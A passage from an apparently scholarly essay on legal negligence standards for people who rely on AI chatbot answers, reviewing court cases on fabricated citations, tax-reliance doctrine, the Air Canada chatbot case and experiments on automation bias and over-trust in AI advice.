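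Good faith is no defence either. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), a publisher of trade directories, which planted false entries in them to catch copiers, accused a rival of copying ten. The judge's law clerk spent an hour phoning around and found that nine of the ten listings contained no false information, so they were not evidence of copying. The publisher argued that a client who signs a court paper should be liable only for bad faith. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four and judged the publisher by what a reasonable inquiry would have found, much as the English judges had judged Menlove.

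Being without a lawyer does help in other ways. Since *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), federal judges have read a pro se complaint more generously than one drafted by a lawyer. But in *McNeil v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court said it had never suggested that ordinary procedural rules excuse the mistakes of people who do without counsel. The committee that drafted the 1983 version of Rule 11 wrote that the standard is the same for everyone who signs a filing, but that judges may allow for the special circumstances of people without lawyers.

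In practice, courts make that allowance mostly when they set the penalty. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter a repeat, and a warning is often enough to deter an embarrassed first offender. An opponent who wants a sanction must also first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the paper.

### How many people have done this

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The best available count of self-represented litigants covers only the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%, involved self-represented litigants.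 If the share were the same worldwide, about 1,400 of the 2,334 cases would involve them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) is consistent with this estimate, reporting that most entries worldwide involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve lawyers.

These are counts of decisions, and some people appear more than once. They can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident or contained fake cases that nobody noticed. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline.

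American judges have mostly been lenient with people who have no lawyer. Of the fifty latest decisions in Charlotin's database in late April 2026, 31 concerned self-represented litigants. Judges warned or admonished fifteen of them, ordered two to explain themselves, struck out the filings of two and made two pay money. Two lost their cases over the citations, and the database records no consequence for the other eight. Four of the nineteen lawyers in the same batch had to pay. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reported that New York state judges were also not imposing big fines on non-lawyers.

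### What the judges decided

For the strict view, later courts most often cite the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024). Molly Kruse had won a claim for unpaid wages, and Jonathan Karlen appealed without a lawyer. Of the 24 decisions his brief cited, 22 did not exist, including "Smith v. ABC Corporation" and "Jones v. XYZ Company", names that might have made a layperson suspicious. The other two did not support his points. Karlen apologised and said he had paid an online "consultant", who claimed to be a California lawyer, less than 1% of what a lawyer would have charged. He said he had not known that the consultant would use AI.

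The court answered that Missouri's version of Rule 11 applies to parties as well as attorneys, and that it could not relax its standards for non-lawyers. It added that other people without lawyers had won appeals there using free, public case law. It dismissed the appeal and ordered Karlen to pay $10,000 towards Kruse's legal fees. Besides citing invented cases, Karlen had left the brief unsigned and ignored an order to file an appendix, and the appeal had no merit anyway. The court awarded the money under its rule on frivolous appeals, so it is hard to say how much he would have had to pay for the citations alone.

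Ten months later, the Colorado Court of Appeals was more lenient in *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024). A tenant suing his landlords had filed a brief citing eight invented decisions, but he admitted using AI and apologised. The court imposed no penalty because no Colorado appeal court had dealt with the problem before, and the landlords had neither pointed out the fakes nor asked for their fees. It warned that it might not be so patient with the next person. *Kruse* was also the first such case in its court, so novelty cannot fully explain the different outcomes. Karlen's other failures probably made more difference.

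In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), a man suing Amazon in a Mississippi federal court cited seven cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge found that he had broken Rule 11 and ordered him to pay the costs that the fake citations had caused Amazon. This is perhaps the most natural remedy, since the person who failed to check the citations pays the resulting costs.

Some recent penalties have been heavier. In April 2026, according to Charlotin, a federal judge in Chicago struck out a filing by Ifeoma Obi, who was suing Cook County, because it contained an invented case and false quotations. The judge ordered Obi to pay $9,750, then cut the sum to about $5,000 without giving a reason. In the same week, the Oregon Court of Appeals dismissed Kelly Bartholomew's challenge to the state's utility regulator because the papers cited three fabricated cases. Dismissal can be far harsher than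 a fine because it ends a claim that might have been valid.

English procedure has no direct counterpart to Rule 11 for litigants in person (people who represent themselves). Judges rely on costs orders and, for deliberate deception, on contempt of court. Lee, a barrister, had listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by the end of October 2026. One of the more lenient decisions is *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025), in which a man defending his claim to pandemic support payments cited three tribunal decisions that did not exist. The Upper Tribunal ruled for the tax authority on the law but did not think him highly culpable, because he had no legal training or professional duties and may not have understood that the material was fictitious.

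Hamad Al-Haroun, who was suing Qatar National Bank in the English High Court, did his own legal research with AI tools and sent the results to his solicitor, who put them before the court. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Al-Haroun accepted responsibility, but in a June 2025 decision the judges thought it extraordinary that a lawyer should rely on his client for legal research, and they referred the solicitor to his regulator. A lay person who gives an AI answer to a competent professional to act on has, in effect, done the checking that courts expect.

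These decisions concern the easiest kind of check, which is whether a cited case exists. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a free website where a user can paste in a citation and find out in seconds. Other errors are harder to find. Hicks notes that checking whether a real case supports the point takes a careful read, that checking whether a later court has overturned it usually takes a paid service, and that spotting a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client. In *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025), a British taxpayer's AI-assisted argument cited genuine decisions that did not support his case. The tribunal did not criticise him for dishonesty and gave practical tips, such as asking the tool for the exact paragraph of a judgment and for the weaknesses of the argument.

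If models stop inventing cases, the remaining mistakes will mostly be of this harder kind. "Reasonable under the circumstances" should then mean that litigants without a lawyer must read the decisions their argument depends on, but it would be unfair to penalise them for misunderstanding those decisions.

### When a human adviser excuses a tax mistake

American taxpayers who plead reasonable cause for a mistake usually try to prove that they followed professional advice. In the leading case, *United States v. Boyle* (1985), Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's estate, hired a lawyer to prepare the estate tax return. The lawyer's office left the deadline off its calendar, the return was filed three months late, and the IRS charged a penalty of about $17,000. Boyle had called several times and believed that the lawyer was handling the return.

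The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because anyone can know that a return has a due date and can check whether it was filed. It treated advice on what the law means differently. "Most taxpayers are not competent to discern error" in such advice, the Court said, and requiring a second opinion would defeat the purpose of hiring an expert. So a taxpayer may generally rely on an accountant who says that a payment is not taxable. The Court left open what happens when the adviser gets the due date wrong.

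In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court required taxpayers who rely on advice to prove that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance, that they gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that they actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment. The taxpayers in the case, medical practices and their doctors, had bought life insurance through a scheme that promised large deductions. Their defense failed because they had trusted the insurance salesman, who was not a tax professional and stood to profit from the sale.

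Of the requirements for relying on professional tax advice, a chatbot's user will find the adviser's competence the hardest to prove. Courts normally look for a licence or a record of experience, and a chatbot has neither. Regulators cannot discipline or fine it for careless advice, as they can a human preparer. The tax regulations also define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer". The tax code's definition of "person" includes companies, so a taxpayer could argue that the advice came from the company that runs the chatbot. A judge might accept that for a service that a tax firm sells as tax advice and takes responsibility for, but probably not for a general-purpose chatbot. The taxpayer could also argue that if a system answers tax questions better than the average accountant, it is odd to excuse people who trusted the accountant and penalise people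 who trusted the system. But the taxpayer would need evidence of the system's accuracy on that kind of question.

Proving what information the taxpayer supplied is easier, because the saved conversation shows every word. That record can also defeat the defence by showing what the taxpayer left out. Suppose a nurse asks whether she can deduct her home office and does not mention that she is an employee. A self-employed person may be able to, but an employee cannot on a federal return. An accountant would have asked about her job. If the chatbot didn't, she will have omitted the deciding fact without knowing it was relevant.

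A dated AI conversation from before the filing is better evidence of good faith than a half-remembered telephone call. Rephrasing the question until a welcome answer appeared would count against a taxpayer, as would ignoring a reply that advised seeing an accountant about that item.

A taxpayer who fails this test can still plead an honest mistake under the more individual standard in the tax regulations. The most important factor under that standard is the taxpayer's effort to work out the right tax, and a careful session with a chatbot counts as some effort. Ruth would do worse under this standard than most people because she keeps books for a living.

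### The "TurboTax defence"

Cases about tax software suggest how judges might treat chatbots. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), a couple blamed their errors on TurboTax, a program that asks questions and fills in tax forms. The Tax Court upheld the penalty because the errors came from how they had used the program, not from the program itself. In *Bulas v. Commissioner* (2011), an accountant had claimed, among other things, a deduction for a bathroom at home that his family and guests also used. The court again held that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence.

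In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the Tax Court excused a software user who had typed a figure from an unfamiliar form into the wrong place. The judge accepted this as an isolated mistake by someone who had tried to get his return right. The court used a simplified procedure for small cases, so the decision is not a precedent.

The reasoning in *Lam* and *Bulas* depends on the taxpayers having entered the wrong information, such as a personal expense listed as a business one, into a program that worked. It does not cover a chatbot that receives all the right facts and misstates the law. That mistake is closer to the bad advice in *Boyle*. *Lam* and *Bulas* still help the tax authority when the user's question was incomplete, as the nurse's was.

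### Harber and the question nobody has decided

British tribunals ask whether the taxpayer had a "reasonable excuse". They judge the taxpayer's conduct objectively, against what a reasonable person with the same experience and in the same situation would have done. Under the legislation, relying on another person does not excuse a failure to notify a tax liability unless the taxpayer took reasonable care to avoid the failure.

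Felicity Harber sold a rental property, did not report the gain and received a penalty of about £3,265. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023) she argued that her mental health and her ignorance of the law excused her. She gave the First-tier Tribunal summaries of nine decisions in which taxpayers had won, none of which was genuine. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them, and when the judge asked about AI, she agreed that it was possible. Six of the summaries used the American spelling "favor", and some repeated the same phrases.

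The tribunal accepted that the taxpayer had not known the cases she cited were false and did not know how to look them up. It rejected her suggestion that the false cases made no difference, because invented cases waste public money and the time of others waiting for a hearing. It did not penalise her for citing them, but she lost the appeal. Ross Martin (2023) reports that the tribunal found she had been leading a normal life and collecting rent, and that nothing had prevented her from seeking tax advice.

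The AI material in *Harber* played no part in the taxpayer's failure to report the gain and appeared only later, when she was arguing about the penalty. Lawyers nevertheless sometimes cite the case as a ruling on AI advice. Neither British nor American tax judges appear to have decided whether a taxpayer has an excuse if they gave a chatbot the full facts before filing and followed its wrong answer. The British test probably gives such a person a better chance because it considers the particular taxpayer.

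### The airline's chatbot

A customer won in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The reply indicated that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim.

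Moffatt had to show, among other things, that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal member said the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also suggested that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which the member called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the fares, plus interest and fees. The decision is not binding on other courts.

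The decision can be reconciled with *Kruse*, although Moffatt's check would have taken one click and was easier than Karlen's. Even an easy check is required only of someone with a reason to make it, which the Hand formula reflects in its probability term. An airline knows its own refund rules, so a customer has little reason to doubt what it publishes about them. The conversation also took place nineteen days before the public release of ChatGPT. A customer who relied on a similar answer today might have a weaker case, but it would still be odd for an airline to argue that customers should doubt its own chatbot.

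The source of an answer also matters because it determines who should have got it right. Air Canada was legally responsible for both its correct web page and its chatbot's incorrect reply. Karlen's answer came from a consultant and Harber's from a friend, neither of whom had any connection to the opposing party. Ruth's claim against the chatbot company falls between these cases. The company supplied the answer, but it was about her wall, which the company had never seen, and not about the company's own business. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge gave weight to a general-purpose chatbot's warnings that it could be wrong. Air Canada's customer apparently saw no such warnings.

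Courts are also likely to be stricter when a user saves effort by putting someone else at risk, because people are more entitled to take chances with their own money than with somebody else's. Moffatt risked only the price of two tickets. Karlen's opponent had already won the wages she was owed, and then had to pay lawyers to hunt for cases that did not exist. On that view, a court should be more demanding when Ruth's injured friend sues her than when Ruth sues the company over her own wrist, even though the formal standard is the same in both claims.

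The tax cases fit this pattern only loosely. The public loses when someone underpays tax, yet *Boyle* lets people rely on a professional's advice without a second opinion, because they cannot judge the advice themselves and the professional is accountable for it. People also cannot judge a chatbot's legal or medical answers, but companies do not yet accept responsibility for those answers as accountants do for their advice.

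## How people rely on AI answers in experiments

The tax rules excuse people who trust an accountant because a layman cannot judge tax advice. Psychologists have tested how well people judge advice from machines since the 1990s, and in the last few years researchers have run similar tests with chatbots. People mostly judge this advice badly, accepting wrong answers almost as readily as right ones, and they often feel more confident afterwards. The experiments provide only part of the answer to the legal question of whether that excuses anyone.

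### Automation bias before chatbots

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system misses, despite available contrary evidence. Researchers studying pilots named it and distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as Ruth did when she took down a wall that the chatbot had wrongly said was safe to remove. An omission error is overlooking something because the system did not flag it. Ruth would have made this error if the chatbot's list of hazards had left out the gas pipe behind the plaster and she had cut through it without looking.

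*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, steering and watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that watched the gauges and prompted them when they needed to act. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to give a prompt, its users noticed only 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap should alarm anyone designing a modern cockpit.

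These students could have checked with a glance, so they were plainly careless under the Hand formula. Alberdi (2009) objects to calling such errors "over-reliance", because the word suggests that people have decided to trust the machine too much. A prompt can also change where a person looks and what they notice, even if they are trying to be careful. That matters in court because a lapse of attention that almost nobody can avoid is a weaker ground for blame than a decision not to check.

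Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fake fire for *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. Then smoke filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot offered to guide them out. It pointed to a back exit instead of the marked door people had come in through, according to GTRI, the university's research institute, and all 26 volunteers followed it.

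The volunteers may have guessed that the fire was not real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists that among several explanations the researchers considered, along with politeness and a belief that following the robot was part of the experiment. Only a robot that made mistakes during the emergency itself put people off, and even then some of them followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. I would not put much weight on such a small and artificial study, but it suggests that seeing a system fail once is not enough to make people wary of it.

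### Medical questions

Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do next. Some people used one of three AI models, while a comparison group used whatever they would normally turn to at home, which for most was a search engine. People with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, against roughly 47% for the comparison group and about 95% for the models working alone. People with a model chose the right next step less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the comparison group.

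Much of this was not over-reliance. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. They also left out facts that a doctor would have asked for. Two people described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in slightly different words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A layman does not know which detail matters, so it would be harsh to call the second person careless for leaving it out.

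Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people can tell good medical answers from poor ones. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the GPT-3 answers and put 56% in a high-accuracy group and the rest in a low-accuracy group. The researchers ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. In the second, people rated ten answers without knowing their source.

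| Answer written by | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow it (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, so people were about equally willing to follow all three. In the first experiment, people correctly identified whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer about half the time, as they would by guessing.

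The HealthTap doctors' replies were short and sometimes garbled, and participants found them harder to understand, which probably explains some of the doctors' low ratings. "Low accuracy" also covers answers that most of the physicians marked only as "maybe" right. Participants were imagining a patient's problem, so nobody's health depended on their ratings. The comparison between the two GPT-3 groups is the useful one, because the answers had the same style and differed only in accuracy, and participants barely noticed the difference.

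*What's the Difference?* (2026) explains that lay users have no training in weighing one diagnosis against another, so they have little basis of their own for checking a recommendation.

### Legal questions

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 people living in the UK. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from a Reddit forum, and collected an answer to each from GPT-4o and from a lawyer in the field. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

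When the researchers hid the source, people preferred the chatbot's answers, by 7.23 to 6.74 in the first experiment and 7.08 to 6.82 in a repeat with new participants. When they revealed it, there was no real difference (7.42 to 7.30). In the third experiment, people could tell the two kinds of text apart somewhat better than chance.

The researchers did not grade the advice, but some of their published examples show why its quality matters. One person asks about a council that has refused permission for a metal fence and insists on plain timber. GPT-4o accepts that the council is entitled to do this and recommends complying. The lawyer says that a fence of permitted height normally needs no planning permission, and that the general rules do not limit its colour or material, though a conservation area might. Someone who followed GPT-4o's advice could give up a right without knowing they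 had it. In another example, the questioner cites a misnamed statute. GPT-4o repeats the wrong name, while the lawyer works out which Act the ticket must have referred to.

Both kinds of advice scored around 7 out of 9, so participants generally said they were willing to act on either kind. But the study measured only what people said they would do about other people's problems, which is easier than actually acting on advice about their own.

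### How far people overestimate a model

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. Some got multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and others got trivia. The researchers picked questions that the models often got wrong, so the models' accuracy ranged from 50% to 63%.

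People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling which answers to doubt. The study measures this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Software could have used these probabilities to flag many of the doubtful answers, but the wording of the explanations gave readers little sign of which ones to doubt. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

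In the multiple-choice experiments, people also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they gave the model's. This doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it blindly, since they would have done slightly better by agreeing with it every time. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### When the researchers control the errors

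Steyvers and colleagues could not control when the models were wrong, but Shaw and Nave (2026) did so in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Shaw and Nave's 1,372 participants answered seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with equal confidence.

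In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to a chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. Their average confidence was 77%, against 65% for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were false. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the machine's answer in place of one's own reasoning.

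The 80% figure overstates the damage, because some of those people would have made the same mistake without any help. The wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and those working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy of about 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a fairer measure.

These figures can also be used to estimate how often the chatbot had to be right to raise its users' average score. If it is right on a share q of the puzzles, the average score with it is 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q), which passes the 45.8 scored without it when q is about 36%. In this experiment it was right on about half, so its users did better overall, averaging roughly 51%. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better or worse chatbot, which is a guess. But a court hears only about the occasion when the answer was wrong, and relying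 on the chatbot may look foolish on that occasion even if it is a good habit over a year of questions.

In a second study, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Those working alone got 33% right with the time limit, against 47% without it. With the limit, regular chatbot users got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 12% when it was wrong. The groups are not strictly comparable because people chose whether to use the chatbot regularly, but the pattern suggests that people with less time to think, such as a parent with a feverish child at three in the morning, gain more from a good answer and are less likely to catch a bad one.

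The third study is the most relevant to the law because it gave people a reason to be careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without these incentives. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Still, they accepted most of the wrong ones. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so the study doesn't show which one caused the improvement, and real users rarely get such feedback.

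In Shaw and Nave's studies, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that, among people using a chatbot to look things up, those who trusted chatbots more did better when the first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. The same was true of people who were more familiar with chatbots. Since *Vaughan v. Menlove*, courts have refused to adjust the standard of care for differences in intelligence, and they would presumably refuse to adjust it for a trusting nature.

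### Whether training protects

If knowing about automation bias protected people from it, the remedy would be to teach users about it, and those who had been taught would have less excuse. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protected 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

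Doctors who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on a scale of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors who received recommendations with them. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, roughly 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, which was optional.

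The trial shows that wrong AI answers can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because there was no group of untrained doctors for comparison. Experience seems to help a little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

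In a later aviation study, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). People find it easier to doubt the advice they see than to notice that advice is missing. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

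These results suggest that knowing chatbots make mistakes does little to help laypeople spot them. If specialists with years of practice accept wrong suggestions in their own field, a bookkeeper is unlikely to catch them just by reading carefully.

### When people trust too little

People sometimes rely on algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often went back to human forecasts, even when the program was plainly more accurate. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference: people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People's preference seems to depend on the task and on whether they have just seen the machine fail, though the Georgia Tech evacuation doesn't fit that pattern.

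*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, reports experiments in which people who were told the source of medical advice intended to follow a chatbot's advice less closely than a physician's. Shekar's main comparison did not tell people the source. The results are compatible, because people can like a chatbot's prose when they don't know its source and rate it slightly lower when they do. Chatbot users know the source, so the blind comparisons probably overstate how much they trust the chatbot.

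Trusting AI too little can also do harm. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Access to it made no significant difference to their scores, yet GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Like the public in the Oxford trial, the doctors with access mostly failed to benefit from a tool that was better at diagnosis than they were.

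Deferring to a system more accurate than you is sensible, as Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) acknowledges in summarising Shaw and Nave's work. It becomes over-reliance when the answer is wrong and the person could have done better without it or by checking. By that definition, many people in these experiments over-relied, but Steyvers' participants mostly did not, because they had no better knowledge of their own and the researchers gave them no way to check.

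### What the experiments leave out

These experiments used old models. Shekar used GPT-3, from 2020, and Steyvers used GPT-3.5, a Google model of similar age, and a small version of GPT-4o. Bean, Schneiders, Qazi, and Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o or other models from 2024. Today's systems make far fewer mistakes, so the share of users harmed by trusting them should be lower. The findings about people are probably less outdated than the findings about models. Nothing suggests that readers have become better at spotting errors in fluent prose, and they get less practice at it when a system is nearly always right.

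Tests of newer medical tools have mostly examined the tool alone. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and much of the concern is about undertriage, which means steering patients towards less urgent care than they need. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that part of the measured failure comes from the test format, which forces the model to choose a letter and doesn't let it ask the patient questions. The ChatGPT Health paper also cites evidence that patients act on a model's medical advice regardless of its quality. If that evidence consists of studies like Shekar's, the claim is too strong, because those participants only reported what they would do.

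Few studies observe real decisions because researchers cannot ethically give sick people bad advice and wait to see what happens. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, showed people screenshots of conversations, partly to avoid giving overprescribing advice to anyone facing a similar choice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gets closer to real life. At a large public hospital in Sichuan, patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a doctor, and the researchers linked the conversations to the hospital's records. One of the paper's concerns is that advice can be slanted without being false. Developers train models to be cautious about medication, so patients may arrive leaning towards tests and away from drugs. Taking a chatbot's answer to a professional is a good check, but the patient's leaning may still influence the consultation.

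The biggest gap in the research is in engineering and home repair. There seems to be no published experiment in which lay people decide whether to act on a chatbot's advice about a wall, a boiler or a fuse box. The repair study by Rahman and colleagues graded the models' answers but did not test what people did with them. Physical work may make people warier, since it takes time and eventually lets them see the structure for themselves. It may instead make them less wary, because someone who has bought the tools and cleared the room wants to get on with it.

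### The average person and the careful person

If most people in Ruth's position would have believed the chatbot, her lawyer would want to argue that she was reasonable, because the reasonable person is the ordinary person and ordinary people rely on chatbots.

This treats the reasonable person as an average, which has some merit. People can fairly expect each other to do what members of the community generally do, and a standard that most people fail every week gives them little guidance. Jurors also don't have to invent a model of perfect conduct. The rival reading is that the reasonable person is an ideal, someone who takes the precautions worth taking whether or not others do. The Hand formula fits this reading because it doesn't refer to what people usually do.

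American courts officially judge care by what people should do, even when few people do it. Learned Hand gave the best-known reasons in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tug owners were at fault for lacking working radios even though few other tugs carried them. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but noted that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." He thought some precautions were so necessary that leaving them out was inexcusable even if everyone did so. The third *Restatement* states the rule more mildly, treating compliance with community custom as evidence of care but allowing a jury to find negligence anyway.

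*The T.J. Hooper* fits chatbot users more closely than it first appears to, because a radio was cheap and so is a phone call to a pharmacist. But the tugs belonged to businesses that had years to consider what equipment to carry, and Hand was criticising a trade for being slow. An individual who asks a chatbot one question about one wall has no fleet to equip and no others in the trade to consult. A jury could follow the case and still give more weight to common practice among householders than Hand gave to that of tug owners.

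I think the more useful distinction is between what people cannot do and what they do not bother to do. Courts already draw it for drivers. They do not blame a driver for taking a second to react, because every driver needs about that long, but they do blame one for speeding, although most drivers speed. The experiments show both kinds of failing. Shekar's and Steyvers' participants could hardly tell a bad answer from a good one by reading it, and Qazi's results with doctors suggest that teaching people to read more critically has limited effect. That is close to an inability, so it would be unfair to find a user negligent merely for not noticing an error on the screen. But when Shaw and Nave offered small rewards and feedback, the share of answers that participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%, which shows that some of the failing is a matter of effort.

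These experiments reveal little about whether people check an answer elsewhere, which is the step that would have saved Ruth. Steyvers told the people answering trivia not to look anything up, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids. The studies therefore measure whether people can spot an error by reading the answer, while the legal question is mainly whether they should have checked it elsewhere. A person who cannot judge an answer by reading it has more reason to ask someone else. Proof that nearly everyone would have believed the chatbot therefore does little to help a homeowner who could have called an engineer, though it helps much more when there was nobody to call.

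Inflated trust could also reduce how much checking the law requires, if courts adopted the typical user's estimate of AI error. The Hand formula uses the probability of error that a reasonable person would have estimated, and Steyvers' results suggest that typical estimates are too low. In the wall case, this would make a difference only if the typical user thought a chatbot working from just a photograph had at most a 1 in 270 chance of being wrong. It could decide closer cases, such as whether to ring the pharmacist about two common painkillers.

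### How jurors judge it

A jury usually decides whether someone was reasonable, whatever the appellate courts have said. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested how ordinary people understand the term. Some participants gave the average quantity of various things, others the ideal quantity, and others the reasonable one. The reasonable figure generally fell between the other two. To use invented numbers, if people thought that the average user checks one medical answer in ten and that an ideal user would check nine, they might call four or five reasonable.

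This suggests that jurors will expect users to check more than they currently do, though less than the Hand formula might require. It also means the standard can fall, because if people check less as chatbots improve, jurors will probably come to see less checking as reasonable. That is harmless if the chatbots have improved on the question at issue.

Two experiments asked lay people to judge professionals who followed or rejected AI advice. In one of them, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor receives a treatment recommendation from an AI system and the patient is harmed. They varied whether the system recommended standard or unusual care, and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation. Participants judged doctors more favourably for providing standard care and, separately, for following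 the AI. They judged doctors who rejected a recommendation of standard care more harshly than those who accepted it, but gave no comparable credit to doctors who rejected a recommendation of unusual care.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. With no AI in the story, 56% of participants would have held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed. The figure was 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. It was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, which was not reliably different from the 56% with no AI.

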